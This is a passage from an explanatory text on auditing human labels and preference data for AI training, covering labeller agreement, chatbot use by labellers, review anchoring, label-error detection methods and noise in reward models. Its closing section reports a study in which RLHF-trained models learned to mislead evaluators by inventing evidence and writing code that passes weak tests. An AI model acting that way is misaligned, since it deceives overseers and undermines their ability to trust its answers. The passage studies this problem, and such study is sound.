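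People can still choose an answer first and make up a reason afterwards, or have a chatbot write one. The project required everyone, including people who labelled in Italian or Hindi, to write explanations in English so that the vendor's staff could audit them. This may have encouraged chatbot use a little. The project asked for a reason whichever answer people chose, so nobody could save effort by picking a particular answer.

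### What agreement between labellers shows

In repeat labelling, several people label the same item. This catches individual slips and guesses, because people who make mistakes independently will often disagree. It also lets the team take a majority vote. If each labeller has a 10% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

So three labellers reduce the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, and five reduce it to about 0.9%.

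Liao and colleagues prove that extra votes help only if each labeller is more likely to be right than wrong. On the emission values that broke a rule in the instructions, people were right only 31% of the time. If they had judged independently, a majority vote among three would have been right about 23% of the time, and among five about 18%. These items need clearer instructions or an expert rather than more labellers.

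Liao and colleagues also show how to reduce repeat labelling. They built a statistical model that predicts when a labeller will disagree with the eventual majority, and cancelled those assignments in a simulation on the street photographs. This removed over 35% of the repeat labels and still gave the same majority answer for more than 99.9% of questions. The saving is worthwhile when dissenters are usually wrong. But the method treats the majority answer as correct, so when the majority is wrong, it cancels assignments that would have given the right answer.

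Teams often report repeat labelling as a rate of agreement, which can be high even when nobody is reading. Suppose two careless labellers each mark 95% of a chatbot's answers "safe". Out of 1,000 answers, they both choose "safe" for 905 and "unsafe" for five, and they disagree on the other 90. They therefore agree 91% of the time. But two people who picked "safe" at random 95% of the time would agree almost as often:

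0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.91 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.05. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, so the two labels on each item contain almost no information about safety.

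Kappa also falls when one label is rare, even if the labellers are good. Take two people who each catch 90% of unsafe answers, wrongly flag 2% of safe ones, and make their mistakes independently. If half of the answers are unsafe, their kappa is 0.78. It drops to 0.61 if 5% are unsafe and to 0.27 if 1% are, although their raw agreement rises from 89% to 96%. A company that demands a kappa of 0.7 on every project would accept the same two people's work if half of the answers were unsafe and reject it if only 5% were.

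It helps to look separately at the items that at least one person called unsafe. The careless pair agreed on 5 of 95 such items. If 5% of the answers were unsafe, the good pair would agree on about 41 of 87.

### When labellers copy the same chatbot

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it can't detect errors that labellers share because they relied on the same source. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 answers are unsafe, and both labellers paste every answer into the same chatbot, which recognises only 60 of the unsafe ones and never flags a safe one. Each labeller then miscopies 1% of the verdicts. They will agree on about 98% of items, with a kappa of about 0.85, and both will miss roughly 40% of the unsafe answers. Adding a third labeller who uses the same chatbot, or taking a majority vote, won't correct the chatbot's errors.

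An auditor can test whether labellers are using chatbots by running a few popular ones on gold items, whose answers she knows, and looking for labellers who make the same mistakes. Correct answers will match whether or not a labeller used a chatbot, so only shared mistakes are informative. Gold items that chatbots get wrong are particularly useful.

Labellers were using chatbots soon after good ones became available. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise abstracts of medical papers. From keystroke records and a program trained to recognise machine-written text, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used an LLM. The study was small, and chatbots summarise well, so the figure may not apply to other kinds of labelling.

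Cox (2026) provides more recent evidence in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a report for the news site 404 Media. He spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, who stayed anonymous because their employers did not permit them to talk to the press. Two said companies had removed people for using AI. One claimed this happened "all the time" and that, in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. Another contractor admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of LLMs and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

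Cox also obtained a document with rules for contractors who review other contractors' work. Reviewers must not use AI detectors, which the document calls unreliable, or any other AI, including Grammarly and AI translation. They should judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead of relying on one clue. Contractors told Cox that the signs to look for include repetitive words, heavy use of em dashes and very fast work. Reviewers must not tell a labeller why they suspect AI use, because that would make it easier to hide.

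This evidence doesn't show how common the practice is, because the claims about numbers are anonymous and nobody can count the people reviewers missed. Wrongful rejections are just as hard to count. Reviewers may reject people who naturally write repetitively, use em dashes or work fast, and labellers who don't know the evidence against them can't contest it. A company could measure both kinds of error by giving reviewers a mix of work it knows to be human and work it knows to be machine-written.

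A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately chose the worst one. Random choices mostly add noise, but deliberately bad ones are more harmful because they push the model in a consistent direction. Someone doing this can still pass the obvious attention tests.

### Time limits and training

Workers take some shortcuts because of their working conditions. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a report by a union of Google workers and an advocacy group, draws on a survey of 160 American data workers and 15 interviews. Many employers give workers an estimated time for each task, and more than half of the workers given estimates felt that the times were often too short to do the task accurately. Of all the workers surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks they hadn't been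 adequately trained for. Workers also complained that the standards for judging their work were unclear. Their median pay was $15 an hour, compared with the $28 to $90 that Community Alignment's vendor paid.

Two organisations that campaign for workers gathered these answers from a fairly small group, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. But a company can easily check whether its own time limits are too short by giving some labellers twice as long on a random selection of items and comparing the error rates. If the extra time removes many errors, the limit is too short. The company can also test its instructions by asking several new labellers to explain a rule in their own words before they apply it.

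Monitoring also has drawbacks. *Engineered Precarities* (2026), a report from Germany's development agency, GIZ, draws on more than thirty-five expert interviews. It warns of harsh discipline, intrusive monitoring, uncertainty and strain when software measures and evaluates data workers. Workers who fear that a slow hour could lose them access to work have good reason to stop rereading difficult tables.

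### Reviewing an answer that already exists

In a second review, another person checks a finished label. This can catch slips, as well as misunderstandings of the instructions if the reviewer knows them better. It fails if the reviewer agrees without looking. Even a reviewer who does look may be influenced by *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. Anchoring also arises when people correct labels suggested by a model, a method companies like because it's faster than labelling from scratch.

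*Bias in the Loop* tested several ways of arranging this work. Each participant checked ten suggested emission values. The first three were either all correct or all wrong. The results were based on the other seven, four of which were wrong. The researchers presented the suggestions as AI output, but had written them themselves to resemble real language model errors. Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Half could also win a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%.

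As mentioned earlier, people who had to type a correction rejected fewer suggestions, so they let more wrong values through but also rejected fewer correct ones. Overall accuracy was therefore similar, at 68% with compulsory corrections and 66% without, and the difference disappeared in the fuller statistical analysis. Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions had a clear effect. Attitudes mattered more, as people who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than people who liked it.

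An accuracy of 66% to 68% is poor, given that someone who rejected all seven suggestions would have scored 57%. In ordinary work, where most suggestions are correct, accuracy can make a careless reviewer look excellent. If 5% of suggestions are wrong, a reviewer who accepts everything is 95% accurate but catches no errors. A company should therefore measure missed errors and false alarms separately. Beck and colleagues also suggest splitting the job, so that one group decides whether each suggestion is right and another corrects the rejected ones. The first group then can't save effort by accepting a suggestion, because they don't have to correct the ones they reject.

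The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show whether the suggestions made people more or less accurate overall. It confirms that people miss many errors even when their only job is to look for them. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work which found that people's errors are more systematic when they are given suggested labels than when they label on their own.

Reviewers can approve a model's labels more often than the human labels that developers use to test it. Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2022), in *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, studied entity linking, the task of finding names in a text and matching each to the right Wikipedia page. For eight standard datasets, they showed Mechanical Turk workers the original human labels and labels from two models. Workers could confirm each label, find a better page or remove the label.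 One worker checked each document for each source of labels, and the study collected 167,432 judgments.

Workers often confirmed the models' labels at a higher rate than the human ones. The models also scored much better than on the usual test, which counts a label as wrong unless it exactly matches the human one. Ding and colleagues conclude that exact matching is too strict and that models sometimes outperform the human labellers. The first conclusion is well supported, since many of the mismatched labels were reasonable. The second is less certain because workers could confirm a label with one click but had to search Wikipedia to replace it, which probably raised the approval rate for every source. This may have helped the models more if their mistakes were more plausible than people's. No group linked the names from scratch, so we can't tell from the study whether workers approved labels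 because they were correct or because they were easy to accept.

The study also shows a general limit of second review, which is that a reviewer who sees only existing labels has little chance of noticing what somebody left out. Between 10% and 70% of the names that workers confirmed, depending on the dataset, were missing from the original human labels. The workers could not add names, so the researchers found these only because the models had labelled them.

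An auditor can measure anchoring by hiding the suggestion on a random sample of items, for example 5%, and having people label those from scratch. An expert who doesn't know which items had suggestions then checks a sample of both kinds. If people make more errors when they see a suggestion, the company can weigh those extra errors against the time saved. For high-stakes items such as reference solutions, it may be worth always having the second person work without seeing the first person's answer, then comparing the two.

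### Help from language models

An LLM can help a reviewer by pointing out possible faults in an answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI trained a model to critique computer code. Contractors inserted bugs into code so that the researchers would know what the model should find. For naturally occurring bugs, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model caught more bugs than human reviewers did but also described some that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that labellers had rated flawless.

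A critique is easier to check than a bare verdict because the reviewer knows where to look. The usefulness of an LLM's objections also depends on how accurate it is compared with the labellers. Zhang and colleagues tested how accurately GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, could judge which of two chatbot answers better expressed a given set of values. They labelled 120 comparisons by hand, showed the model each pair in both orders, and counted contradictory verdicts as a tie. The model's accuracy was about 86% when comparing traditional with secular values, and 78% on a second pair of values.

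Suppose an LLM reviewer is right 86% of the time on a task with two possible answers, the labellers are right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The LLM's answer will differ from the labellers' on 17.6% of items, and the LLM will be wrong on about three quarters of those. A human reviewer who always accepted the LLM's answer would reduce the accuracy of the labels from 95% to 86%. Current models may do much better, but a team can find out only by testing them on its own items.

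*Bias in the Loop* found that people who liked AI missed more errors, so reviewers who trust AI are probably the most likely to accept bad objections. They may also treat the absence of an objection as proof that a label is correct. The project rules that Cox obtained avoid both problems by banning reviewers from using AI, but this also gives up its help in finding errors. A less drastic approach is to have the reviewer record her verdict before she sees the LLM's objections, and then let her change it. Comparing the two verdicts on gold items shows how many errors the LLM helped her catch and how many correct labels it led her to reject.

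## Finding wrong labels in a finished dataset

Once labelling is over, an auditor has only the finished dataset. Several methods use a model to flag labels that look wrong, which people can then check. Two measures of how well such a method works are its *precision*, the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and its *recall*, the share of wrong labels that it flags.

### Confident learning

The best-known method comes from *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019). The auditor splits the dataset into, say, four parts, trains a model on three and uses it to predict the labels in the fourth. She repeats this until every item has predictions from a model that didn't train on it. These *out-of-sample* predictions are necessary because a model can memorise the labels it trains on, including the wrong ones.

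She then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the model gives to that class across the items bearing its label. Suppose photographs are labelled "cat" or "dog", and the thresholds are 0.8 for cat and 0.7 for dog. If a photograph labelled "cat" gets a probability of 0.75 for dog, it is above the dog threshold, so the method counts it as a dog and flags it. A photograph labelled "dog" that gets 0.75 for cat is not flagged, even though cat is the more likely class, because 0.75 is below the cat threshold. Separate thresholds compensate for a model that is more confident about some classes than others.

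The method collects these counts in a matrix. With invented numbers for 2,000 photographs, it might look like this:

| | Counted as cat | Counted as dog | Below both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 labelled "cat" | 720 | 80 | 200 |
| 1,000 labelled "dog" | 30 | 570 | 400 |

The 80 and the 30 are the suspected errors. To estimate the total number of errors, the auditor scales each row up to include the items below both thresholds. Since 80 of the 800 counted "cat" labels look wrong, she estimates 100 errors among all 1,000, and by the same reasoning 50 among the "dog" labels, which gives an estimated error rate of 7.5%. She checks the suspected errors in order of *margin*, most negative first. The margin is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other, so the first photograph above has a margin of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5.

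Large numbers in the matrix can also be a sign of badly defined classes. In the training set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the largest count was 645 images labelled "projectile" but suspected of being missiles. Another large count came from "maillot", a swimsuit class that the dataset contains twice, which is a problem that relabelling images can't fix.

To test confident learning, Northcutt and colleagues changed 20% or 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The method found 84–91% of the planted errors, with a precision of 67–78%. But it assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the item's true class, and the planted errors met this assumption by design. Real labellers make more mistakes on dark or cluttered pictures, which are difficult for the model too.

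### The 2021 audit of ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten popular datasets (six image, three text and one audio) for *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They showed flagged examples to five Mechanical Turk workers each, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers confirmed it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. The error rate for whole datasets averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for QuickDraw, a huge collection of doodles. In ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers commonly use as a test set, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors, or nearly 6%.

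These rates are minimums because the workers saw only flagged items. To find out what the method had missed, experts examined 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images, spending 67 seconds on each label, compared with five for the Mechanical Turk workers. They found a problem with 16% of the unflagged images, which raised the estimated error rate for ImageNet from 6% to nearly 20%. In more than half of those cases, the picture showed a second object as well as the labelled one, so the label was incomplete rather than wrong. Excluding these cases, about 28% of the flagged labels and 7% of the unflagged ones were wrong.

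These figures give the method's recall. If a method flags a share f of the items, and the error rate is a among flagged items and b among the rest, then

recall = f × a / (f × a + (1 − f) × b)

Confident learning flagged 11% of the images, so its recall was about one third (0.031 / (0.031 + 0.061)), far below the 84–91% for planted errors.

Correcting the label errors left the ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged, although people often cite the study as showing that such errors change which model comes out on top. The ranking changed when Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labelled images, so that the corrected ones made up more of the test set. Once the corrected share rose from about 3% to 9%, the weakest model, ResNet-18, overtook the larger ResNet-50. On the corrected images alone, ResNet-18 came first and the original top model fell to 29th. The researchers suggest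 that larger models had learned the systematic mistakes in the labels. This is plausible, but the way they chose the images probably exaggerated the effect. They used ResNet-50 to flag possible errors, and counted an image as correctable only if most workers preferred the alternative label that the method suggested. This probably favoured ResNet-50 and its smaller relative ResNet-18, which took the top two places on those images.

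Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the ImageNet validation images from scratch in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators agreed on a definition of each class, then drew boxes around the objects in each image. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class. In an earlier relabelling, called ReaL, people accepted or rejected classes that models proposed. For 14% of images, the two sets of labels differ on whether the original label is right, so even a careful audit gives only an approximate error rate.

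An auditor can also search any dataset for duplicates with conflicting labels, which takes little effort and no trained model. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes groups of duplicate images in which every copy had a different label.

### Watching how a model learns each label

Models tend to learn common patterns first and memorise exceptions later, so their behaviour during training can help reveal wrong labels. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) averages each item's margin over every pass through the data, calculating the margin from the model's raw scores instead of its probabilities. Suppose a mislabelled photo of a dog has margins of −4, −3, −1, 1 and 2 over five passes. The final margin is positive because the model has memorised the wrong label by then, but the average of −1 still points to the error.

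The auditor sets a cut-off for suspiciously low averages by adding fake items to the training data, such as real pictures assigned to a class that doesn't exist. The model can learn these only by memorising them. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes the usual cut-off, the 99th percentile of the fake items' averages. The auditor treats any real item with a lower average as possibly mislabelled.

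*Dataset Cartography* (2020) sorts items by the average probability that the model gives to an item's label during training, and by how much that probability varies. Items with a high average and little variation are easy to learn, and those with a lot of variation are ambiguous. Items with a low average and little variation are hard to learn, and these often turn out to be mislabeled. Some are correctly labeled but difficult, so people still need to check them.

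An auditor who receives only the finished model can't use either method, and simpler checks find few of the errors. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained image models on crowdworkers' labels, 40% of which were wrong, until the models reproduced at least 99% of the wrong labels. Comparing the models' predictions with the labels therefore revealed at most 1% of the errors.

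Li and colleagues' own method uses *gradients*, the adjustments that training on an item would make to the model's parameters. Once the model has learned a label, these adjustments are tiny, but they still form a pattern across the parameters. The method compares each item's pattern with the average pattern for every class. It then gives the item the label of the closest other class, and flags the item if the new label fits better. This found 31–72% of the errors, depending on the dataset and model, with a precision of 94–98%. The precision would probably be lower in a cleaner dataset, which has more correct labels to flag by mistake. They also found that a copy of the model saved after two passes through the data was easier to audit than the final one, so it's worth asking developers to keep an early copy.

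### Asking language models to relabel

An LLM can relabel the items using the original labellers' instructions, and the auditor can then check the items where its labels differ from the original ones. The LLM does not need training on the dataset, and using several LLMs can reduce false alarms.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) tested this on ImageNet with two models that accept images, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A label counted as wrong only if both models rejected it. Among images that other models had failed to classify, the two models found 68% of the errors identified in the relabelling by Volkov and colleagues, with a precision of 86%. On randomly chosen images they found 47%, with a precision of 68%, though that sample contained only about 32 errors. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusual photographs, one human annotator found 14 wrong labels among 140 images, and the two models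 caught one. A team therefore can't assume that an LLM's recall on one kind of item will hold for another.

The table compares these results with two others. One comes from a simple check by Guo, which flags an image if 66 ordinary image classifiers all get it wrong. The other comes from *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), which tested methods for finding missing or misplaced boxes around objects. One method flags boxes with a high loss, meaning that a model's predictions fit them badly. The recall figures for confident learning on real errors and for the 66 classifiers follow from the published error rates.

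| Method | Data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | CIFAR-10, planted errors | 67–78% | 84–91% |
| Confident learning | ImageNet, real errors | 28% | about 33% |
| All 66 classifiers wrong | ImageNet, real errors | 61% | about 21% |
| Gradient patterns | Crowdworkers' labels, 40% wrong | 94–98% | 31–72% |
| Two LLMs agree | ImageNet, random images | 68% | 47% |
| Two LLMs agree | ImageNet, hard images | 86% | 68% |
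| High loss | Boxes around objects | often below 20% | up to 41.5% |

The rows come from datasets with different error rates, so they don't show which method is best. But apart from the planted errors, most recall figures are below 70%, and several are below 50%.

LLMs seem to work best alongside people. Volkov and colleagues found that when GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators on a set of difficult images, the annotators accepted its answer about half the time. Accepting every objection would therefore have introduced about as many errors as it removed. Beck reports that having LLMs propose emission figures from company reports, and non-experts settle the doubtful cases, substantially reduced the work left for experts.

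### When the error becomes the pattern

All the methods that train on the dataset look for labels that break a pattern. If labellers make the same mistake often enough, these methods learn it as part of the pattern and don't flag it.

Suppose a company labels tables in sustainability reports as showing either a firm's own emissions or its suppliers' emissions. A thousand of the tables use a template with a confusing heading, and labellers wrongly mark 900 of them "own". A model trained on these labels will learn to predict "own" for this template, so its predictions will match the 900 wrong labels and make the 100 correct ones look suspicious. If the company accepts the model's suggestions, it will replace the only correct labels it has for that template. Methods that track how labels are learned during training have the same problem, because the 900 wrong labels are easy to learn.

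Real datasets contain many errors like this. Guo's figures imply that a typical classifier trained on ImageNet reproduces the wrong label for about 47% of the mislabelled validation images, which it did not see in training. With 1,000 classes, this is very unlikely to be chance. Volkov and colleagues found that correcting the validation labels raised the accuracy of LLMs by 5 to 6 percentage points, but raised that of models trained on ImageNet labels by at most 1.2. The models trained on ImageNet labels had apparently been marked correct for repeating the dataset's errors.

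An extreme case is RVL-CDIP, a dataset of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. Larson and Leach reviewed the whole dataset in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Yet the best published model agrees with 98.8% of the test labels. If the test set has the same error rate as the rest, an auditor who checked every label the model disagreed with would find at most 1.2 / 10.5, or about 11%, of the errors. Consistent mistakes may not be the only reason the model agrees with wrong labels. The training set contains near-duplicates of 35% of the test documents, which makes it easier for a model to repeat a memorised label.

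A model trained on other data can help find wrong labels, because it hasn't learned this dataset's mistakes. But an LLM may have seen the dataset's labels during training, or may misread a confusing heading the same way the labellers did. Peters and colleagues warn that when a model and the labellers misinterpret the same kind of item, they agree and nobody notices the error.

### Fresh expert labels and separate groups

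Finding consistent errors requires someone who knows the task to relabel a random sample without seeing the existing labels. The sample must include items that no method flagged. The experts found out how much the 2021 ImageNet audit had missed by checking 1,000 unflagged images.

Experts can make consistent errors too if they work from a bad definition. Larson and Leach had to write definitions for all 16 categories before they could count errors, because the original dataset had none. Volkov and colleagues revised theirs repeatedly as new cases came up, and they point out that a wrong definition affects every image in the class. It's worth having a second expert look for cases the definitions get wrong before anyone applies them to thousands of items.

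A stratified sample also shows which categories, sources or labellers have the most errors. In RVL-CDIP, 1.5% of the résumés had wrong labels, compared with 31.3% of the letters. An unusually high error rate in one group often has a specific cause, such as a vague definition or a labeller who misunderstood a rule.

Measuring the worst groups precisely takes many checks, however. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) simulated audits to estimate label accuracy in the three worst classes of a ten-class image dataset. The better of its two sampling schemes needed a median of 3,850 checks, and the other needed 6,550. A team with a smaller budget can compare groups roughly and investigate the ones that stand out.

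Grouping the data by labeller or source can also improve confident learning. Normally, the auditor splits the data at random, so every labeller's habits appear in all the parts. If she instead holds out all the work of one labeller or source at a time, the model won't have learned the mistakes particular to that group before predicting its labels. This should expose habits unique to the group, but not a misunderstanding common to all the labellers.

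### What to do with a flagged item

A team can relabel a flagged item, drop it, give it less weight in training, or keep it and mark it as disputed.

Relabelling keeps the item in the dataset, but the new label has to be right. The gradient method of Li and colleagues proposed the correct label for 39–93% of the wrong labels it was applied to, with a median of 73%. A person should therefore choose the new label, and the form shouldn't push them towards the model's suggestion. In the 2021 ImageNet audit, Mechanical Turk workers chose the suggested label for about 25% of the flagged images, while the experts chose it for 18% and more often said that neither label fitted.

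Dropping flagged items takes less effort and often works well when errors are common. Li and colleagues retrained models without the flagged items in 22 settings with wrong labels, and test accuracy rose every time, by 11.6 percentage points on average. Removing the same number of items at random changed accuracy by less than two points. Northcutt and colleagues planted errors in 20% of CIFAR-10 labels and found that dropping flagged items raised accuracy from about 79% to 91%.

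The benefit is smaller when the data is already fairly clean. Dropping suspect images from the ImageNet training set improved accuracy only modestly. Dropping suspect items also removes difficult, correctly labelled ones that a model may need. Of the images that all 66 of Guo's classifiers got wrong, 39% had correct labels, and many of these showed several objects. For a rare class or an unusual source, paying to relabel suspect items is safer than dropping them.

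Dropping the errors can also leave too few examples of some classes. Confident learning corrects this by giving the remaining examples of those classes more weight. In the cat and dog example, the auditor estimates that 950 photographs really show cats, of which 900 have the right label. After dropping the errors, she would give each remaining cat photograph a weight of 950 / 900, or about 1.06.

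Giving suspicious items less weight avoids having to either keep or remove them, but the evidence for it here is weaker. In the same CIFAR-10 test, a method that reweighted the training loss reached 78–81%, hardly better than ordinary training. Confident learning's inventors ran that test on planted errors, so it doesn't settle how well reweighting works on real ones.

Some flagged labels are disputed rather than wrong. VQA v2, a dataset of questions about pictures, has ten human answers per question and treats the most common one as official. Guo found that for 19% of questions, fewer than half of the annotators had given the official answer. Among questions that six models all failed, that share was 66%. Replacing one disputed answer with another doesn't help, so the team should keep all the answers or leave the question out of any test that requires a single correct answer.

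The team should correct the test set before it judges whether any of this has helped, since the test labels usually share the training labels' errors. It also has to check the items that the model appeared to get right. Guo rescored models on the part of a difficult benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, whose images come from ImageNet. Accepting the newly found labels as well as the original ones raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. On the images that had new labels, accepting only those labels raised it from 64.3% to just 65.3%, because 13% of the model's original successes had matched objects that weren't in the picture. A team that reviewed only the model's apparent mistakes would have missed these false successes.

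## Auditing human preference data and reward models

Some tasks, such as summarising a sustainability report, have no reference solution. Developers instead show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They train a reward model on these choices, then use its scores to train the main model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An auditor has to check both the choices and the reward model.

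### From comparisons to scores

A reward model reads a request and an answer and outputs a score, r. The *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for analysing paired comparisons, converts the scores of two answers into the probability that people will prefer A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If a reward model gives two responses equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1.39 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 80%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 7 can't be interpreted by itself.

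Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −ln P. If people chose A in 80% of comparisons with B, the best fit scores A higher than B by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. The reward model therefore learns the rate in the data, including any part of it that comes from raters' mistakes. Some developers skip the reward model and train the main model on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which builds on the same formula and so has the same problem.

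### Random mistakes and shared shortcuts

Suppose careful raters would prefer A 80% of the time, but raters accidentally flip 20% of their choices. The data will record a preference for A of

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A's lead falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still gets the higher score. With a true preference p and a flip rate e, the recorded preference is 0.5 + (p − 0.5) × (1 − 2e), which stays on the same side of 50% as p when e is below 0.5.

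Now suppose A is the shorter answer, and careful raters would prefer it 70% of the time. In 30% of comparisons, raters pick the longer answer without reading. A can win only when somebody reads, so the data records

0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

and the reward model learns to score the longer answer slightly higher. If careful raters had preferred the longer answer 70% of the time, the same shortcut would have raised its recorded share to 79%.

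Both kinds of failure produce almost the same number of errors. The random flips make 20% of choices wrong, and the shortcut makes 21% wrong (0.3 × 0.7, since blindly choosing the longer answer is sometimes right). An auditor who measures only the overall error rate can't tell which problem the data has.

More data overcomes the random flips. Showing that people prefer A takes roughly four times as many comparisons at 68% as at 80%, but enough comparisons will always show it. When raters use the shortcut, more data only makes the wrong conclusion more certain. After 1,000 comparisons, the 49% for A has a margin of error of three points, so the result is unclear. After 100,000, the margin is 0.3 points and the longer answer clearly wins. Adding raters to each comparison doesn't correct this error either. If three people choose independently and the majority decides, 68% rises to about 76%,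 while 49% falls to 48.5%.

A real reward model is rarely trained on the same pair twice. But training combines evidence from similar pairs, and length is easy to detect in all of them.

### How often raters disagree

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published estimates of how often choices differ from a trusted standard, such as experts' choices. The estimates were 19–37% for crowdworkers comparing chatbot answers, 21–37% for reward models, and 15–41% for language models used as raters.

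Ordinary raters also disagree with each other. *TaP* (2025), a project that generates preference data automatically, reports that people agreed on almost 80% of 300 pairs, compared with 60–75% elsewhere. If every pair had a right answer and each rater made independent mistakes at a rate e, two raters would agree on (1 − e)² + e² of pairs, so 80% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 11% of the time. The true error rate is lower if some disagreements are a matter of taste, and higher if raters take the same shortcut. Language models agreed with each other on more than 90% of the pairs, but this could be because they have the same biases.

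Some raters may have no real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies the survey research on satisficing to two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. Leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters at random would change some close verdicts too, so inconsistency may not explain the whole 18.6%.

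*RLTHF* (2025) tried to correct the choices in two datasets by reversing those that a model disagreed with. The reversed choices made up 25% of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons of assistant answers, and 20% of TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Models trained on the altered datasets improved more than models trained on the originals. This suggests that the reversals corrected more errors than they introduced, but it doesn't show that a quarter of the choices in HH-RLHF were wrong.

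### What noise does to the trained model

Gao and colleagues also measured how much noise in preference labels matters. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth and used them to label which of two answers was better. They then corrupted 5–50% of the labels, trained a small language model on the full set with DPO, and counted how often the reward model scored the small model's answers higher than those it gave before this training.

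At noise rates below 30%, ten more points of noise reduced this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase reduced it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45% noise and did harm at 50%, where the choices contain no information. This fits the formula above, since 45% noise turns an 80% preference into 53%, which is still a majority for the same response.

Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of noise: random flips, flips that were more common when two answers had similar scores, and random errors in the scores themselves. All three did similar damage, and they concluded that the amount of noise matters more than its type. But none favoured longer or friendlier answers, so the conclusion applies only to mistakes that are equally likely in either direction. The large reward model had also learned from human choices, so any shortcut those people shared counted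 as correct.

Two common methods for preventing overfitting did not reduce the damage. Discarding the least certain choices helped with some kinds of noise, but it would probably do little against a shared shortcut, because a reward model that has learned to prefer long answers will be confident about them.

Newer experiments often have the same gap. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes randomly flipping the preference labels on a fixed share of pairs as a standard protocol. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) is more realistic because it lets the chance of a flip depend on the content of the two answers.

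### When models learn to convince the evaluators

If people approve answers that merely look right, training may produce answers that look right more often. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small language models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs.

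For the questions, the researchers tried a general reward model trained on people's votes between chatbots and another trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, to imitate how people check code. Evaluators then judged 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from before or after this training. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned bonuses for correct judgments.

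| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval ratings rose by 6 to 14 points, but the models were hardly more accurate. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They put in no less effort than before, using the full three minutes on questions before and after training and spending slightly longer on the later programs. The question-answering model had become better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programs had become harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded correct answers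 instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less.

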